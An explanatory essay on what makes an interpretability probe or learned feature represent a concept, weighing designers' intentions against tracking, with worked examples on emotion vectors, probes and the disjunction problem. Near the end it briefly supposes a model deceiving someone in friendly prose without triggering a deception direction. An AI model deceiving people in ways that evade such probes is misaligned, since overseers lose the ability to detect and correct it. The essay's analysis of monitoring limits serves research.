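# What makes a model feature or probe represent a concept: its designers' intentions or its success in tracking

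## What is being claimed when a feature or probe is said to represent a concept?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. They often say that a model "represents" something, such as anger, a grammatical tense, or the Golden Gate Bridge. Each claim involves a measurable pattern in the network and a label, the word or phrase that somebody has attached to the pattern to say what it stands for. For example, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026), describes 171 such patterns in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for each word on a list of emotions.

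When researchers label a pattern inside a model "anger", the label can be wrong, and it is not obvious what would make it right. It might be right because the researchers meant the pattern to stand for anger, because the pattern rises and falls with the anger in the text, because training shaped it to register anger, or because the model's response to an angry person depends on it. Often all of these are true and nobody has to choose between them, but the choice matters when only some of them hold.

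### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into short pieces (tokens) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers for the input, called an activation. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score. For example, an activation of (3, −1, 2) and a direction of (0.5, 0, 0.5) give a score of 2.5. Many researchers assume that a high score along the right direction means that a concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

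A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. The researcher collects texts, labels each one by whether the concept applies, runs them through the model with its weights frozen, and saves the activations. Training then adjusts the probe's weights so that its predictions match the labels as often as possible. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the values the probe has learned, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, W is a direction in activation space. Researchers have used such probes to look for grammatical case, number and tense, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes.

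If the probe also does well on texts held out from training, the concept is "decodable" from the activations. Klein (2026) points out in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that decodability is the usual evidence that the score measures the concept. A poor result is harder to interpret because the activations may lack the information, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors without fitting a classifier. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion (twelve on each of 100 topics), averaged the activations over the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. The result for "angry" is a direction along which angry stories differ from the rest. Properties of the text unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores, so the team also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral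 transcripts. They call the results "emotion vectors", or "emotion probes" when they use them to read off scores. Both names fit, because the researchers calculated the directions from differences that already existed in the network. They could also use the vectors for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts they did not think to probe for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the activation from that list. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activation, z is the long list, D is the step that rebuilds the activation from z, and λ sets how heavily training penalises large or numerous non-zero entries. Each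 entry has its own direction, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a single concept. Individual neurons often do not, since one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. Training uses no concept labels. A person or another language model adds them afterwards by reading the passages on which an entry is most active and writing a phrase that seems to sum them up.

A neuron, a direction or one of these dictionary elements is a learned feature if it arose in training and nobody assigned it to a concept beforehand. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues count something as a feature of a concept only if its activation both predicts the concept and causally affects how the concept appears in the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable working definition, but it includes two of the disputed conditions.

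### Vehicle and content

"Feature" is ambiguous in another way. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, finds that two influential interpretability papers each use the word in two senses. Sometimes a feature is a part of the network, connected to other parts by weights, and sometimes it is a property of the input that neurons respond to, such as a dog's snout. Williams separates these senses with two terms from philosophy. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

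Questions about content and questions about vehicles require different research. For a vision model, the content question might be whether it represents dogs or merely fluffy things, and the vehicle question whether it uses one neuron or a direction across many. Someone could answer the vehicle question completely and still not know whether the model represents dogs or fluffy things.

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" loosely, for any intermediate activation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reserve the term for internal components whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. They also distinguish representing a property, such as anger, from representing a whole fact, as in "the writer is angry", which is a claim about a particular person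 and can be true or false.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, rather than continuously tracking how any one person feels. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" score rose in the later layers, although the user had expressed no terror. The team also found separate, nearly perpendicular directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and the emotion of the other party. So "anger" could be a fair label for a direction that would be wrongly labelled "the writer is angry".

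A claim that a direction represents the writer's anger combines three questions: whether the direction represents anything, what it represents, and whether it is accurate for a given message. An example from *Representation in large language models* (2025) helps separate them. A person who can find their way around Toronto with a map can use the information in it, while a person who can only soak up spilled milk with it cannot. The first question is whether the sheet of paper is serving as a map at all, and the second is which city it maps. Both need answers before we can ask whether it puts a certain street in the right place, because the same line might be wrong about Toronto and correct about another town.

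Measuring how much information a state carries will not answer all three. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares a person with normal sight and a person whose glasses flip the image from left to right. Their internal states carry the same amount of information about where things are, yet the person in the glasses reaches the wrong way. We would naturally say that this person's visual system misrepresents the scene, but the statistics alone don't justify saying so. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's well-known notion of information, information cannot be false. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains, a state carries the information that the writer is angry, in Dretske's sense, only if the writer is angry.

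### Activation, output and label

Suppose a model reads a customer's message, "I have now explained this three times." The model's activation is high along some direction, a probe that an engineer has attached to the model outputs 0.9, and the engineer's screen shows "the writer is angry". Any of these three might represent something, and they need not represent the same thing.

The activation belongs to the model, and later layers can use it. The probe's output is a number computed outside the model, which the model ordinarily never receives, so it is more like an instrument reading. Klein measures what a score tracks in the text and leaves open what the model computes with it. The label consists of English words, whose meanings English speakers have settled. If someone attached the label "the writer is angry" to a randomly chosen direction, the label would keep its meaning, but it would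 describe the direction falsely and would not make it represent anger.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported a negative result for a probe trained to identify a character's underlying emotion, out of fifteen, whether or not the character was showing it. Accuracy on held-back dialogues ranged from 39% to 83% across five kinds of scenario, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe over ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotion in them. Despite the probe's accuracy on the test dialogues, the team hesitated to conclude that the model's activations held a lasting representation of how a character feels, and suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

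### Whose intentions?

When somebody says that a feature stands for what its designers meant it to stand for, "designers" could be any of four groups.

Developers choose a language model's training data and objective, but seldom its internal parts. As Barez and colleagues put it, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, a model probably predicts an angry character's next words better if it has some internal marker of anger, so such a marker may well form even if the developers never thought about emotions.

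A researcher who trains a probe has a definite concept in mind, the intended concept, and expresses it by choosing and labeling examples, though the examples may express it badly. Whoever labels a learned feature does so after the feature already exists, so the label doesn't affect what the feature does. Often the labeler is another language model, and then it is unclear whether it intends anything.

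The engineer who builds a concept into the architecture is in a stronger position than any of these. In a concept bottleneck model, the engineer sets aside a layer of units, assigns each one a human concept before training, and forces the network to reach its answer through that layer, so the intention helps shape the unit. However, some later variants let the layer carry extra information to recover accuracy, and Barez and colleagues note that uninterpretable information then leaks into it.

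One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its researchers then looked for emotion vectors in the model. The researchers meant a vector to pick out anger, but that is very little evidence about whether the company meant Claude to have an anger direction.

### Five test cases

Suppose a language model answers customers' messages for a company. When it treats a customer as angry, it apologises and offers a refund. The label is always "the writer is angry", and the facts in the table are assumed for the example.

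| Case | The item | What it tracks | Does the reply depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A direction with the label | Anger | Yes |
| B | A probe meant for anger | Capital letters | Left open |
| C | A direction with the label | Anger | No |
| D | A probe meant for anger | Nothing: it scores at chance | No |
| E | A direction that nobody intended or labelled | Anger | Yes |

Case A has rough counterparts in real models. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the "hostile" vector while it considered certain activities, its preference for those activities fell by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale used in chess. But because tracking and use agree in case A, it cannot show which of them makes the label true. The content is also less clear than it seems. A direction that rises with the customer's anger and leads to an apology might mean "this person is angry" or "apologise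 now". Similarly, Anthropic's team found that emotion scores on the last token before Claude's reply predicted the emotion of the reply (a correlation of 0.87) better than scores at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

Case B can go unnoticed. Let T be 1 for an angry message and 0 for a calm one, and let N be 1 if the message is in capitals and 0 otherwise. Klein compares a score equal to T with a score equal to T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, angry messages get 1 or 1.5 on the mixed score and calm ones get 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every angry message above every calm one, but capitals change only the mixed score. Case B goes further because the probe responds only to capitals, but it would still appear to detect anger on data where angry customers nearly always type in capitals. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly warns that probes can pick up style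 when it correlates with the labels in their training data. Suppose a customer writes "HAPPY BIRTHDAY TO YOUR TEAM" and the probe gives 0.9. That score is a mistake if the probe represents anger, but correct if it represents capital letters.

In case C the tracking is as good as in case A, but it has no effect on what the model does. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information that earlier processing leaves in the activations and later layers never read. Such cases are hard to establish in practice, because a researcher can remove the information (an ablation) and find the reply unchanged when the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. They are also hard to classify once established. Baker and colleagues say that whether an unused state is a representation may depend on whom one asks. It is also disputed whether there has to be a single right answer. The map of Toronto raises a further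 difficulty, since somebody could consult it even if nobody does. It is not clear whether a direction that no later layer reads can count as a representation just because a later layer could read it.

In case D, only the maker's intention connects the probe to anger. Its scores do not vary with anger, and its direction has no effect in the model. People would still call it a failed anger probe, which seems different from a failed sarcasm probe even if the two contain the same numbers. That difference may lie in the probes themselves or only in the people who made them.

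The direction in case E has the same tracking and the same effects as in case A, but nobody has discovered or labeled it. If a direction gets part of its content from a label or an intention, this one has no content until somebody finds it and labels it "the writer is angry", even though labeling it changes nothing in the network. If intentions contribute nothing, it is harder to explain why the probe in case D should have anything to do with anger.

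## Can a designer's intention give a feature or probe its content?

The simplest reason to call the failed probe in case D an anger probe is that its maker meant it to be about anger, and on the intention view that is enough.

People decide what many things stand for. They decided that the marks on a ruler stand for centimetres, so if a factory prints the marks too close together, the ruler gives wrong lengths in centimetres, not correct lengths in some shorter unit. An intention can supply the same kind of standard for a probe. The engineer can call the 0.9 for the birthday message a mistake because the engineer built the probe to detect anger. If the probe instead stood for whatever raises its score, it could never be wrong, since anything that raised the score would be part of what it stood for. Anyone who reports a probe's error rate relies on a target they chose before counting the errors.

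The view is most plausible for things people make to inform other people, and harder to defend for the parts of a network that nobody designed.

### Derived intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, not doing something on purpose. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) compare a sock with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sentence is about Paris and the tower and can be true or false, while the sock isn't about anything. But English speakers have to supply the link between the ink and Paris.

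A sentence gets its content from the people who use it, which John Searle called derived intentionality. He thought that a person's thought about Paris is about Paris without anybody having to interpret it, but that computers have only derived intentionality. In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, somebody who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols. The answers make sense to Chinese speakers outside the room, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

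If Searle is right, the intention view follows almost immediately, because a network has no content of its own and any content its parts have must come from the people who build it and read its outputs. But philosophers have argued about the Chinese Room for over forty years, and Cappelen and Dever don't enter that debate. One can also accept derived intentionality without accepting Searle's conclusion about computers. A probe's output could be about anger in the way that a printed sentence is, whether or not the model's own activations are about anything.

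### The stipulation argument

A more detailed argument for the intention view comes from a dispute about scientific models. Philosophers of science had asked how an equation or a drawing of a bridge can represent something when it leaves so much out. Some proposed that a model must resemble its target, others that it must share the target's structure or let people draw inferences about the target. Callender and Cohen (2006) replied in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation* that none of these is necessary.

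Callender and Cohen start from an idea that they credit to the philosopher Paul Grice: we can explain most representations in terms of a few more basic ones, usually thoughts. On Grice's account, a speaker means that p by an utterance if, roughly, the speaker intends it to activate the belief that p in some hearer. Callender and Cohen apply this to the lanterns of Paul Revere's ride. Revere and Joseph Warren presumably agreed on a code beforehand, one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea. When Warren hung two lanterns, he could reasonably intend Revere to believe that the British were coming by sea. The agreement and the intention were enough to give the lanterns this meaning, even though two lanterns don't resemble a sea crossing, and they would have been enough for any other signal.

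So almost anything can represent almost anything. A salt shaker can stand for Madagascar if you say so, and your left hand can stand for the Platonic form of beauty. Whether the representation is useful is a separate question, which Callender and Cohen call pragmatic. An upturned right hand makes a useful map of Michigan because it has roughly the same shape. A left hand would make a poor map, but it would still represent Michigan if somebody stipulated that it did. Representation doesn't require accuracy either. If Warren had hung one lantern while the British came by sea, he would have misled Revere, but the lantern would still have represented an approach by land.

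Probe outputs fit this account well. An engineer who connects an anger probe to a screen intends whoever reads "0.9" to believe that the customer is angry. Callender and Cohen let a vehicle stand for either a thing or a fact, so the engineer can make the score stand for "anger" or for "the customer is angry". On this account, the score represents what the engineer intended even if it doesn't rise with anger, although that would be a reason not to use the probe.

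Callender and Cohen acknowledge that the argument explains the content of lanterns by the content of thoughts, which still has to be explained. Once it is, they suggest, other representations need little further explanation. A further stipulation can't explain the content of thoughts, because nobody can stipulate anything without already having thoughts about it. So if thoughts are the basic case, at least some content does not come from anyone's decision. The stipulation argument leaves open whether the activations of a neural network could have content of that sort. It shows at most that people who can already think about a thing can create a representation of it by deciding to.

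### Symbols, instruments and natural systems

In chapter 3 of *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske sorted representational systems by how much of their power to represent comes from people. In his view, a thing's content is what it has the function of indicating. One state indicates another, in his sense, if the first occurs only when the second does and depends on it, as smoke depends on fire.

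*The Nature of Consciousness* summarises his three kinds. Symbols, such as maps, codes and Warren's lanterns, have no power of their own to represent anything. Instruments, such as gauges, have a real causal connection to what they indicate, but people give them their function. The needle of a fuel gauge moves with the fuel in the tank, and nobody can create that connection by deciding that it exists. But the needle also moves with the current in the wire behind it, and people made it a gauge of fuel rather than of current. Natural systems have indicating functions that no person gave them. An animal's senses are the obvious candidates, since a cat's ability to spot birds presumably helped its ancestors to eat.

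The output of a working anger probe is an instrument reading. Its mathematical relation to the activations and any correlation with anger don't depend on what anyone thinks, but it has the function of indicating anger only because people gave it that function. Unlike the maker of a fuel gauge, the maker of a probe finds its weights by fitting them to examples, and so knows what the probe is supposed to respond to before knowing what it does respond to. A probe whose accuracy is no better than chance doesn't indicate anger at all, so people have no reason to believe its output even though they know what it is supposed to mean.

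A built-in concept unit is also an instrument, but other parts of the same machine respond to it. It is most like the metal strip in an old thermostat, which switches the furnace on or off by bending with the temperature. The strip's function comes from the people who chose it for that job, although the furnace responds to it whether or not anyone is watching. Similarly, an engineer gives an anger unit in a concept bottleneck model its job, and the later layers respond to it. If extra information leaks into the unit, it also does a job that the engineer never gave it.

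Learned features are harder to classify. Nobody assigned them a function, so they are neither symbols nor instruments. They may belong with the natural systems if training can give a component a function of its own. Otherwise they are more like smoke, which indicates fire but doesn't have the function of indicating it. Even if a defender of the intention view traces any function that training produces back to the developers, because they chose the training objective, the developers' intention can't by itself make one direction about anger and another about the past tense. They wanted a model that predicts text well or gives helpful replies, and that intention applies equally to every part of the network.

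The same direction can also be involved in two kinds of system at once. When Sofroniew and colleagues read scores off their emotion vectors, they used directions already in the network as instruments. They gave the scores a function, but this didn't change whatever function, if any, the directions already had.

### Cappelen and Dever's externalism

Cappelen and Dever begin with an imaginary bank customer, Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because an AI system called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. She points to a neuron in the middle whose output starts with the number 13,483 and asks what that means, and the bank can't tell her.

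Looking inside ordinary software can explain what its output means. Cappelen and Dever give a few lines of code that test whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by each smaller number from 2 upwards. When the program prints that 5009 is prime, the printout means what it appears to mean, because being prime is having no such divisor. Nobody can give a similar explanation using SmartCredit's weights. Some people conclude that neural networks have no content. Others suspect that the content is too strange for humans to express, or expect that better tools for looking inside will extract it. Cappelen and Dever think all of them are mistaken to look for content inside the network.

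Cappelen and Dever's alternative is externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the system, such as its history, its surroundings and the community that uses it. On this view, two people with the same internal organisation would have beliefs about different liquids if one grew up around water and the other around a different clear liquid. Cappelen and Dever also compare content with the value of a banknote, which depends on what people do with banknotes. Examining the note's threads or molecules wouldn't explain why it is valuable. They think much interpretability research makes the mistake of looking for content only inside the system.

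Externalists can appeal to a programmer's intention, since it lies outside the system. Cappelen and Dever give it a role in determining content, but they don't let it decide the matter alone. In a dialogue in their book, an AI engineer called Alfred suggests that when the skin-cancer program SkinVision prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", that is "the programmer speaking". The philosopher asks him to imagine a programmer who perversely makes the same result print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". On Alfred's suggestion, SkinVision would then be a terrible piece of legal software. Alfred objects that its training made it a medical detector, and that changing the printed message couldn't undo this.

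A printed sentence complicates the case because its words already have meanings. So the philosopher adds a stop-sign detector whose only output is a blinking red light. If its programmer decides that the blinking will mean "giraffe" but changes nothing in the code, it seems absurd to say that the device has become a very bad giraffe detector.

Cappelen and Dever's own proposal draws on Saul Kripke's account of names. Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because people once gave that person the name and others passed it on, not because speakers can describe the person correctly. Cappelen and Dever look for a counterpart to this naming in SmartCredit's history. They suggest that its outputs mean high risk because people labelled the training cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training scored the network on how well it matched those labels.

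This leaves a choice about what the marks stand for. In one of their examples, a programmer, Pat, goes through thousands of old loans and marks each borrower by whether they defaulted, but gets three of them wrong. If SmartCredit's content is whatever the cases marked "high risk" have in common, it must be something like "high risk, or one of these three people". It is clearly more sensible to say that the content is simply high risk, which is what Pat intended to mark. Pat's intention also helps when some of the borrowers are fictional, because Pat still meant something by the mark even though no record could show whether an imaginary person repaid a loan. Unlike the plan about the giraffe, which had no effect on anything, Pat's intention guided the marking, and the marking shaped the network.

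Some of the designers' other choices may affect content even if nobody makes them with content in mind. Cappelen and Dever compare two ways of penalising a network that gives a truly high-risk borrower a low probability of being high risk. When that probability drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only from about 1.96 to 2.00, while the log-loss penalty rises from 2 to 3. Networks trained with different penalties may handle a difficult group of borrowers differently. On some versions of the theory, their outputs could mean different things even though the programmers intended them to mean the same thing. To choose between versions, Cappelen and Dever propose asking which would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge, so what a score means may depend partly on what the bank plans to do with it.

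In their later *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever consider what happens if a system's output doesn't mean what its designers want it to mean. The makers of a diagnostic system want its output to mean that a tumour is malignant, and it must mean that to answer their question, but their wanting this doesn't guarantee it. Cappelen and Dever claim only that a system might produce English words whose contents English has no expression for.

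All this makes a good case for externalism but a weaker one against interpretability research. Cappelen and Dever grant that a system's internal state may help determine content. Interpretability researchers also rarely try to read content off the weights alone. They use texts to label dictionary entries or calculate emotion vectors, and so already relate the network to something outside it. Studying a network's internals won't explain why they have content, but it can answer questions that studying the bank or its customers can't, such as which direction carries the information and whether the refund depends on it.

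Cappelen and Dever also point out that people have always explained their decisions to each other without knowing anything about the neural networks in their heads. This shows that explanation doesn't require such knowledge, but not that the knowledge is useless. They call that further conclusion "exceedingly tempting" but don't quite prove it.

### A random direction called "deception"

An engineer could fill a list with random numbers, call it the deception direction and display its score on a safety team's screen. If the stipulation argument is right, the score would then represent deception. Many people will take this as proof that the argument is flawed.

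Callender and Cohen could accept the result and say that the score represents deception uselessly, just as a left hand can represent Michigan badly. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't distinguish a decision from a report. The engineer can decide to let the direction stand for deception, and that decision, like the agreement about the lanterns, can't be false. But to say that the direction represents deception in the model is to report something about the model, and here the report is false. Interpretability researchers who label features are making reports, so the engineer's stipulation would hardly satisfy a safety team that found no connection between the score and deception.

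Some of Callender and Cohen's critics draw a similar line. Gabriele Contessa warns against confusing scientific representation with denotation, the way a name stands for its bearer. *Re-inflating the Conception of Scientific Representation* distinguishes symbolic vehicles, which work by convention, from epistemic ones, which people use to gain knowledge, and denies that the difference is only a matter of usefulness. Whether or not both deserve the word "representation", the safety team needs an epistemic vehicle, one it can use to learn about deception. The engineer can't create that by stipulation, which provides only a symbol.

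### Features that existed before their labels

Case E makes it awkward to say that a label gives a learned feature its content, especially when we try to explain the model's replies. Suppose the direction leads to one refund on Monday and another on Wednesday, and a researcher labels the direction on Tuesday. If the label supplied the content, we could explain Wednesday's refund, but not Monday's, by saying that the model represented the customer's anger, although both refunds came about in the same way.

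In Grice's account, as Callender and Cohen describe it, tree rings are natural representations, which represent independently of what their makers or users think. Only things like words and signals need somebody's intention in order to represent. The stipulation argument comes from this account, but the account gives little support to a defender of the intention view who says that before Tuesday the direction merely correlated with anger, as the number of rings in a tree correlates with its age.

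The claim that a designer's intention gives content would be better limited to probe outputs and built-in units, which people make for a purpose, and dropped for learned features. A label on a learned feature is then a hypothesis about something that was already there, and the person who attaches it has no special authority over whether it is true.

### Designers who disagree

Even for a probe, it isn't always clear whose intention counts. One engineer may have wanted it to detect anger and another rudeness, while the contractors who labelled the examples marked any message that seemed likely to end in a complaint. The finished probe has one set of weights, whichever intention counts. If it gives a low score to a furious but polite message, that score is wrong for an anger probe but right for a rudeness probe.

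The team could settle what the probe represents, much as speakers of a language settle what a word means. *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2022) argues, against Callender and Cohen, that scientific representation is communal. On its account, scientists establish a representation through the activities of their practice, which the paper calls licensing. Its example is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. *True Griceanism* (2022) tries to repair the stipulation account by separating what people use a vehicle to represent in a particular context from its general status as a representation. The probe could then represent anger when one engineer uses it and rudeness when the other does, while the team's documentation and usual practice fixed what it represents in general.

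That seems a reasonable way to treat a probe, but it changes the intention view. If a team's practice can overrule the designer, the designer's intention is only one of the things that give the probe its content. And until a new team settles on a practice, there may be no answer to whether the low score was a mistake.

Initial agreement between what designers intend and what a system tracks may not be enough to fix its content. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might correct its makers' mistakes about cancer, come to track a category that makes more medical sense than cancer does, or drift until it tracks a random collection of facts about blood chemistry. The makers wanted a cancer detector in every case, so we can't use their intention to determine in which cases the outputs are still about cancer.

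### Whether a stipulated content explains anything

If two companies run identical copies of a network, and one calls a certain unit "anger" while the other calls it "urgency", both copies still give the same reply to the same message. The difference between the labels therefore can't explain anything that either copy does. This is the most serious objection to using labels to explain a model's behaviour.

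A defender of the intention view can point out that engineers' intentions help explain why a unit exists and why it responds as it does. If they want a unit for anger, they choose examples accordingly and train the network on them. The intention has its effect through those examples. If the examples differ only in their use of capital letters, the engineers will probably get a unit for capital letters instead.

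Stipulated content can also explain what people do. An operator who sees "the writer is angry" on a screen may telephone the customer partly because of what the words mean. The probe's label helps explain the call, just as the lantern code explains why Revere would act on the lanterns.

The intention also sets the standard for error. Cappelen and Dever discuss images of stop signs altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but that a network then fails to recognise. They observe that we can call this misclassification only if the network really was a stop-sign detector. Otherwise the altered images reveal which peculiar property of images it had been responding to. If the designers' purpose decides, the network was a stop-sign detector and it made a mistake. But this doesn't explain the mistake or help anyone predict the next one. For that, somebody has to find out what the network responds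 to, whatever the designers intended.

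## Is tracking a concept enough to represent it?

If intentions can't give a learned feature its content, perhaps tracking does. On the tracking view, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. The directions in cases A, C and E would all represent anger because they track it equally well, even though the model doesn't use the one in case C and nobody has labelled the one in case E. The probe in case B would represent capital letters, whatever its maker intended, and the probe in case D would represent nothing.

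Philosophers took up the idea that tracking something can be enough to represent it because they wanted to explain how thoughts can be about things without relying on anybody who already has thoughts. Stipulation can't explain this, because whoever does the stipulating already has thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* says these theories start from the suggestion that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. In 1981, Dretske defined the relation in terms of information. On his definition, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given certain background conditions, the probability of a dog given that state is 1. Few directions in a neural network are likely to be that reliable. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions looser versions, on which the state need only make a dog more likely, and argues that a successful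 probe shows at least that the activations have mutual information with whatever the probe predicts.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much we learn about one thing by finding out another. If A is whether a message is angry and F is whether a direction fires on it (that is, whether its score passes some threshold), then

I(F; A) = H(A) − H(A | F),

where H(A) is our uncertainty about A beforehand and H(A | F) is the average uncertainty left once we know F. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

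Suppose an engineer has 100 angry messages and 100 calm ones. The direction fires on 90 of the angry messages and 10 of the calm ones. Before checking the direction, the engineer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given message is angry. If the direction fires, the probability that the message is angry is 0.9, and if it doesn't, the probability is 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits in either case, so the direction gives about 0.53 bits of information about whether a message is angry.

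The direction perfectly tracks the property of being a message it fires on. Exactly 100 of the 200 messages have this property, so the uncertainty beforehand is again 1 bit. Knowing whether the direction fires removes all of that uncertainty, so the direction carries 1 bit about the property, the most any yes-or-no signal can carry. If a state represents whatever it tracks best, the direction represents this property and not anger. It would then never be wrong, however poorly it tracked anger, because every message it fires on has the property and every other message lacks it. The ten calm messages it fires on would no longer count as false alarms, and the ten angry messages it doesn't fire on would no longer count as misses.

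The property is obviously gerrymandered, and nobody would use it as a label. But poor tracking can't be the reason, because the direction tracks the property well.

### The disjunction problem

In 1984, Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state in somebody's brain, but a fox seen from far away sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but the state could just as well mean "dog or distant fox", in which case the person has made no mistake. Fodor pointed out that the state will correlate better with "dog or distant fox" than with either one alone, so a theory that bases meaning on correlation seems to imply that the state has the disjunctive meaning.

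Whether the direction correlates better with "angry, or calm and in capitals" than with anger depends on how we measure correlation. Suppose that 40 of the 100 calm messages are in capitals, including the ten false alarms. Every message that sets off the direction then fits the disjunction, so the disjunction has a probability of 1 given that the direction fires, against 0.9 for anger. But the disjunction also covers thirty calm messages on which the direction does not fire. Its mutual information with the direction is therefore only about 0.40 bits, compared with 0.53 for anger, and someone who uses mutual information can call the ten false alarms mistakes. However, a narrower disjunction, "angry, or one of those ten calm messages", scores about 0.76 bits, so by this measure too a disjunction that counts the false alarms as correct can correlate better than anger.

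If a direction represents whatever it fires on, it can't be wrong, so a safety team couldn't measure how often its deception direction misses deception. We also couldn't explain why the direction fired on a message by citing what it represents, because that would only repeat that it fires on that message.

The problem also affects how researchers interpret a model's directions. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an alignment researcher, the researcher imagines an image model with a direction for horses. The direction also fires when the model mistakes a cow at night for a horse. Someone who looks through the images that activate it may conclude that it has several unrelated meanings, when it has one meaning and the model is sometimes wrong. They can't tell which is true from the images alone.

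One commenter on the dialogue suggested checking what the model predicts after the direction fires. If the model then predicts a horse's brown coat, it has made a mistake about the cow. If it treats a brown coat and black and white patches as equally likely, the direction may mean "horse or cow at night". This test is sensible, but it depends on how the model uses the direction, and two directions could track exactly the same images yet lead to different predictions.

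### Near and distant causes

A customer's anger affects the words they type, the words determine the tokens, the tokens determine the activations in the early layers, and those activations determine whether the direction fires. The direction varies with every link in this chain. We want to say that it represents the anger, but it tracks the tokens and early activations more closely.

A network with fixed weights computes the same activation from the same tokens every time, apart from small rounding differences. So the direction carries a full bit about whether the tokens belong to the set that makes it fire. It can carry no more than that about the customer's feelings, and usually carries less, because some furious people write politely and some calm people paste in a complaint someone else wrote.

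In *Disjunction and Distality*, William Roche and Elliott Sober ask whether any theory can solve two problems using only probabilities. The disjunction problem is to explain why a state represents "dog" rather than "dog or distant fox". What they call the distality problem is to explain why it represents the dog rather than a nearer cause, such as the dog's image on the retina. They examine eight simple theories, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. One theory says that a state represents whatever is most probable given the state. This theory can select the dog over the retinal image, but it always selects "dog or distant fox" over "dog". Most of the other simple theories can select "dog" over the disjunction but fail to solve the distality problem. None of the 248 solves both problems, and a further theory based on mutual information also fails to solve the distality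 problem.

A theory passes these tests if it gives the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities, so failing them is serious. Roche and Sober found a theory that passes both, but it squares the probabilities for no obvious reason and fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test. They still think the approach is worth pursuing, and compare it to a research programme in biology, which shouldn't be abandoned just because it hasn't yet solved some problem. But so far, no theory based on probabilities alone has plausibly explained how a state could be about dogs and sometimes be wrong.

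For a language model, it may be less of a problem to say that a feature represents something about the text itself, rather than what the text describes. Perhaps an "anger" direction represents angry writing and not anyone's anger. This would also explain how a model can have a direction for Santa Claus, since it could track writing about him even though he doesn't exist. Accepting this view gives up more in the case of deception, because a direction that tracks deceptive-sounding text may not activate when a model deceives someone in plain, friendly prose.

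### Ideal conditions and the end of training

A natural reply is to count only what a state responds to in good conditions. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a bad season occasionally leaves no ring. Similarly, people seldom mistake foxes for dogs in good light at close range, so we can treat distant foxes as sources of error and not as part of what the concept "dog" represents.

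Considering only what a state tracks in good conditions doesn't rule out the possibility that it represents a nearer cause, such as activity in the retina, because even in perfect light a dog affects the brain only through the retina. Fodor also asked why the state should mean "dog" and not "dog in good light", and why it should still mean "dog" when the light is bad.

It is hard to say what counts as good conditions for a neural network. The message "HAPPY BIRTHDAY TO YOUR TEAM" is short, clear and correctly spelled, so it has no defect equivalent to dim light. We might call capitals an abnormal condition if the direction detects anger, but not if it detects capitals. We therefore have to know what the direction represents before we can decide which conditions are good.

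On Dretske's theory, a state gets its content from the information it carries by the end of a learning period, and if anything else triggers it later, that is an error. Fodor objected that people never clearly stop learning. This objection is weaker for neural networks, because developers usually stop training a network on a particular day and freeze its weights, although they may train it again later.

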